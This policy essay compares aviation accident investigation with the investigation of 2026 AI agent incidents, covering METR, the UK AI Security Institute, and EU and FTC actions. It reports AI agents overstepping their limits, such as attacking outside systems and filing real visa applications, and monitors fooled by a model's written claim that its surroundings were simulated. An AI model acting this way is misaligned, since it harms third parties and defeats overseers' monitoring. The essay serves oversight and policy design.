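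The White House process may have the same weakness as the FAA's reporting programme of 1975. A defence undersecretary, Emil Michael, is designing it, but the task force's other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC. A company that reports to the task force therefore reports to the head of an agency that is investigating AI companies.

### Investigators who depend on an invitation

According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can demand information, seek fines for misleading answers, and evaluate a model with the help of independent experts. But it is a regulator, and it uses these powers to decide whether a company has complied with the AI Act.

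METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has come closer to conducting a safety investigation. It spent six days on site at OpenAI without payment and published a report on the Hugging Face incident on 26 August, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR has since agreed to investigate four other incidents at Anthropic.

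| | Aviation authority under Annex 13 | METR at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | OpenAI's invitation | A contract with Anthropic |
| Time allowed | As long as the investigation takes | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with extensions by mutual agreement |
| Access to evidence | Unrestricted, at least on paper | Data that OpenAI made available | Transcripts, including some from other periods, and employees |
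| Legal protection for interviews | Yes, subject to the balancing test | None specific to safety investigations | None specific to safety investigations |

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. METR could return twice for more data and experiments only because OpenAI invited it. Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as METR needs, but a company under pressure from shareholders or prosecutors could decide otherwise.

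Preparing for an outside investigation can uncover new facts. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of a model's reasoning and actions, before it reported three incidents on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic reviewed using its own model, Claude. Human reviewers spending five minutes on each would have needed more than 400 working years, so any investigator would probably have to rely on AI. But here Claude was checking the conduct of other versions of Claude. Anthropic also found that some of its new monitoring tools would have missed the most serious incident, because they accepted the model's written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.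 An independent board would need review tools it had tested itself, for example by planting known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the tools found.

### The July test and aviation's standard of independence

In another incident in late July, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a test conducted by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the models' usual safeguards.

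AISI stopped the test within an hour of the first alert on 28 July and published its account a week later. It admitted that faulty instructions had led the agent, in some runs, to believe that the task had no permitted solution. It also admitted that its monitoring could not catch such behaviour as it happened, and that it had not reconsidered open internet access "quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

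In its first public response, Anthropic emphasised the testing. It called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On 23 October AISI followed its report with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project. Anthropic also planned its own assessment of the model's conduct in the test.

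AISI's account of its mistakes is unusually frank, but neither AISI nor Anthropic would count as an independent investigator under Annex 13, because AISI designed the test and Anthropic built the model. In aviation, the manufacturer and the airline would supply experts and evidence, but an authority independent of both would write the report. AISI is also part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). AISI relies on developers for access to models without their usual safeguards, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

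An independent investigator would be most useful for questions that involve both Anthropic and AISI, such as what Anthropic told AISI about how earlier models had behaved in similar tests, and who decided which safeguards a tester needed before switching off the model's own. Each organisation could describe its own part accurately and still leave these questions to the other. AISI intends to have METR review the incident, which could help if METR is free to examine both sides.

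Anthropic's other incidents show why a developer's first account needs checking. In July it described three of them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also acknowledged relying too heavily on the models' statements. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but an aviation authority would not have let the manufacturer make either judgment.

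### From disclosure to subpoenas

| 2026 | Disclosures | Official action |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI reports the Hugging Face incident; Anthropic reports three intrusions | European Commission officials confirm talks with both companies |
| August | AISI reports the incident in its own test | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
| September | | The Commission announces information requests to dozens of companies; the FTC's investigation becomes public |
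| October | Anthropic reports that its models misused government and other systems | The White House makes reporting compulsory; the FTC issues subpoenas; the Commission confirms requests to Anthropic and OpenAI |
| December | | Bloomberg reports that formal EU investigations could open this month or in January |

Disclosure led to official action most directly in October. During testing, an Anthropic model could not load a practice copy of a US government form, so it found the real one online and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The task force responded by calling the use of government and other systems "fraudulent" and announcing its reporting mandate.

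In Europe the link is plausible but less simple. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported the Commission's talks with the companies on 31 July, the day after Anthropic's disclosure. The AI Office later sent formal requests because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient in its view, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. But The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) shows that many other companies received requests too, so staying silent would not necessarily have spared a company from questions. OpenAI also could not have counted on keeping the Hugging Face breach secret, because Hugging Face knew about it.

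The American subpoenas are harder to trace to any single disclosure. The FTC began its investigation in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The investigation became public amid scrutiny of incidents that companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, 2026). Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026).

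Other companies have a reason to report sooner if the FTC punishes a company for hiding an incident, but a reason to report less if it punishes a company for an incident that only the company's own report revealed. By early December, neither the FTC nor the Commission had announced a penalty. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

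The EU may not be able to punish the companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents were undergoing tests when they broke into outside systems. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. A safety investigator would need a mandate that expressly covers internal testing, since the incidents happened during such tests.

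### Whether companies have become less candid

Disclosure of AI incidents has not visibly collapsed in the way that LVNL, the Dutch air traffic company, reported after the Schiphol prosecution. Anthropic added the fourth incident and corrected its July account after the Commission had begun asking questions, and it reported the misuse of government systems about a week after the FTC's investigation became public. In late September, developers and security researchers were still examining tens of thousands of incidents, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026).

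This is weak evidence that companies have remained candid. The number of reports depends on how hard companies look for incidents as well as how willing they are to report them, and in 2026 they were looking much harder. They also had reasons to disclose that were unrelated to trust in regulators. Victims might disclose an incident first, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which brings a duty to tell investors about serious risks. Since 9 October, companies have also faced the White House mandate.

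Fear could affect what reports contain before it affects how many are filed. Lawyers might let a company state that an agent had reached the internet but remove the explanation that managers had shortened a safety check. Researchers could compare how many reports from before and after the subpoenas identify a management decision as a cause, and measure the time between discovery and disclosure. Anthropic discovered the October incidents in late September and reported them within about two weeks.

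A comparison with developers that received no subpoena would help, but there are only a few large developers, and all have read the same news. Interviews with their staff might reveal more than the published reports, such as whether lawyers removed causes from drafts or whether anyone decided not to search old transcripts.

### Where the aviation model fits badly

In aviation, an individual controller often decides whether to report, but an AI incident report usually comes from a company, after lawyers and executives have approved it. A company can also calculate whether reporting is worthwhile. Suppose a developer has yearly sales of €20 billion. Its maximum fine under the AI Act would be 3 per cent of that, or €600 million. If a report in California raised the chance of that fine by one percentage point, the expected cost would be €6 million, several times California's highest penalty for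 a single failure to report. This imbalance is smaller under the AI Act, because failing to report can bring the same maximum fine as the conduct a report would reveal.

Anonymity is also much harder to arrange for AI incidents. NASA can make a pilot's report anonymous by removing the names, because thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so details of the model or the test would often identify the company. California plans to publish an anonymised annual summary of incident reports, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A summary that mentioned agents attacking a model-sharing platform would identify OpenAI to anyone who had followed the news.

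Airlines carry flight recorders that regulators have approved, and investigators take them away after a crash. The evidence from an AI incident stays on the computers of the developer, who controls the transcripts, the model and the tools for reading both. Transcripts are also not always reliable, and noze reports that 7 per cent of those METR examined at OpenAI were spoofed.

AI evidence is better than aviation evidence in one respect, though, because investigators can rerun a model from a chosen point in an incident, change one fact and see whether its actions change. Anthropic did this with the three incidents it reported in July. An aviation investigator can't repeatedly put the same crew through the same flight. But a rerun requires the exact version of the model, which the developer may want to delete or retrain because it behaved badly. The AI Act partly addresses this problem for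 high-risk systems by requiring a provider to inform the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

AI work also has no settled standard of conduct. A court can compare a pilot's actions with what a competent pilot would do, using decades of training manuals and licensing rules. AISI described its test settings as common practice in the field, so another competent team might well have chosen them too. AISI's staff would therefore be excused under the substitution test, much like the controller whose colleagues all left the runway marker off. Without a settled standard, nobody can say how far someone's conduct fell below normal practice, so the exception for gross negligence is particularly unclear for AI.

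Standards are starting to appear. Hoefer notes that in October three US agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. A court might later treat these practices as evidence of what a careful developer does. The FTC can also avoid part of that question by asking whether a company's conduct matched its marketing.

### Protecting employees and protecting firms

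The case for protecting an individual engineer is similar to the case for protecting a controller. Logs show which setting was wrong but may not show why she chose it, whether her team always did the same, or what her manager said about the deadline. She could lose her job, and she has little influence over the rules.

Existing laws protect an engineer mainly when she reports other people's wrongdoing. SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against employees who disclose serious dangers and requires an anonymous internal channel for their concerns, but it covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. EU whistleblower law also covers breaches of the AI Act. Neither law gives her much protection if she admits that she skipped a check herself.

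Anthropic's agreement lets its employees share confidential information with METR, so they need not stay silent for fear of breaching their contracts. But a contract between two private organisations cannot stop a court or regulator from demanding METR's notes. Curi reports that the FTC also plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations. If METR received one, no special law on safety investigations would protect its interviews.

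The argument for protecting firms is that many incidents can be found only by the firms themselves. Nobody outside Anthropic could have searched 481 million of its transcripts. A company that expects a fine for each incident it finds may search less. But firms profit from the risks they take, while outsiders bear some of the harm and may need the facts to seek compensation.

A legal duty to search for incidents would deal with this problem better than immunity for companies. A developer that failed to keep and examine its test logs would be breaking the law even if nobody could prove that a particular incident had occurred. Regulators could then reduce, but not cancel, fines for companies that report early. The US Justice Department already offers lenient treatment to companies that promptly disclose their own crimes, cooperate and repair the damage.

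Employees' interviews need stronger protection. A law could bar the use of these interviews against the employee or the firm, as it could for airline staff, and leave logs, emails and contracts open to prosecutors. This would occasionally protect a careless company whose staff had explained the incident only in interviews, not in writing. A duty to keep records would make that less likely.

### Proposals for reporting and investigation

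*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries. It identifies seven design choices, including who sends and receives reports, whether near misses count, whether reporters are anonymous and what happens after a report. The framework is useful because it separates decisions that laws often combine. California, for example, made reporting mandatory, but only for very serious events. A state could keep that threshold for mandatory reports and add a voluntary channel for near misses.

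In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan focus on the information investigators need. They divide possible causes into system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as hidden instructions in a web page; and the agent's "cognitive" errors, such as misunderstanding a request. They argue that public information is rarely enough to distinguish these causes, so developers should keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators.

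After the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed that companies log all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, according to The Decoder. Independent researchers would ideally carry out those investigations, or at least review them. Companies could start immediately, without legislation, but they would still choose which incidents outsiders saw. GovAI's analysis points towards legal duties instead, because the public learned about the 2026 incidents from voluntary disclosures, independent research and the organisations that agents had attacked.

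Other proposals would create a public body. In September, experts called for a new federal investigative agency (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026). In November, members of both parties in Congress proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

The United States tried a similar board in 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security created the Cyber Safety Review Board. It was partly modelled on the NTSB and had members from government and industry. The board published a highly critical report on a breach at Microsoft, but it could not compel anyone to provide evidence. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A new board would need powers to obtain evidence, full-time investigators without ties to developers,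 and members whom a minister could not easily remove.

### One invented incident, decision by decision

An AI developer tests a new agent on a simulated warehouse network. An engineer reuses the settings from an earlier test and skips a four-hour check that the network is sealed off. Most of her team skip it too, because managers have shortened the testing schedule. Over a weekend the agent reaches the real ordering system of a medical supplier and cancels 300 orders. The team stops the test on Monday. The supplier restores the orders, and no patient misses treatment.

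Under California's law the developer would probably have nothing to report, because nobody was hurt and the risk was far from catastrophic. The event might not count as a serious incident under the AI Act either. The White House would still expect immediate disclosure. The table shows how a legislator could arrange a separate safety investigation.

| Decision | Choice in this case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
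| Must the developer report it? | Yes, within 72 hours, because an agent acted on an outside system without permission | Many reports of trivial events |
| Who receives the report? | A safety board with no power to punish, which sends regulators a short factual notice | A regulator may open a case because of the notice |
| How does the board secure the evidence? | The developer must preserve the model, transcripts and settings, and give the board copies or supervised access | Someone has to store a model that may be dangerous |
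| Who investigates? | The board, with the developer and supplier as advisers | Experts are scarce, and many have worked for developers |
| Who can use the engineer's interview? | Only the board, unless the interview shows that she meant to cause harm | A careless person or firm may escape a penalty |
| What can regulators use? | Logs, emails, contracts and marketing | The developer's lawyers will still be cautious |
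| What does the board publish? | The company's name, the causes and its recommendations, but no employees' names or details that would help an attacker | The company may lose customers |

The supplier should hear about the incident before the safety board does, because the supplier may still be able to stop further harm. The developer can tell the supplier which orders the agent cancelled and when, since this information comes from the logs, but it should not share the engineer's account.

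In the interview, the engineer explains why nobody ran the check. If the whole team tells the board that the schedule left no time for it, the board can recommend an automatic check that takes minutes and cannot be skipped. It should send that recommendation to other developers within weeks, because they may use similar tests. Its full report can follow within the year.

The developer still has to decide how to treat the engineer. Punishing her for a shortcut that most of her team took would teach the others to hide it. The developer could require the whole team to run the check, and ask the managers who set the schedule how they expected staff to find the time. If she had disabled an alarm to hide the agent's actions, the developer could discipline her on the evidence of the logs.

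Suppose the developer had told customers that it sealed every test off from the internet. The FTC could compare that claim with the settings and managers' emails, and bring a case for deception without seeing any interviews. If one of the cancelled orders had led to a patient's death, prosecutors could open a criminal investigation on the same evidence. The engineer's interview would still be protected, because the reason for protecting it does not depend on whether the supplier noticed the cancellations in time.
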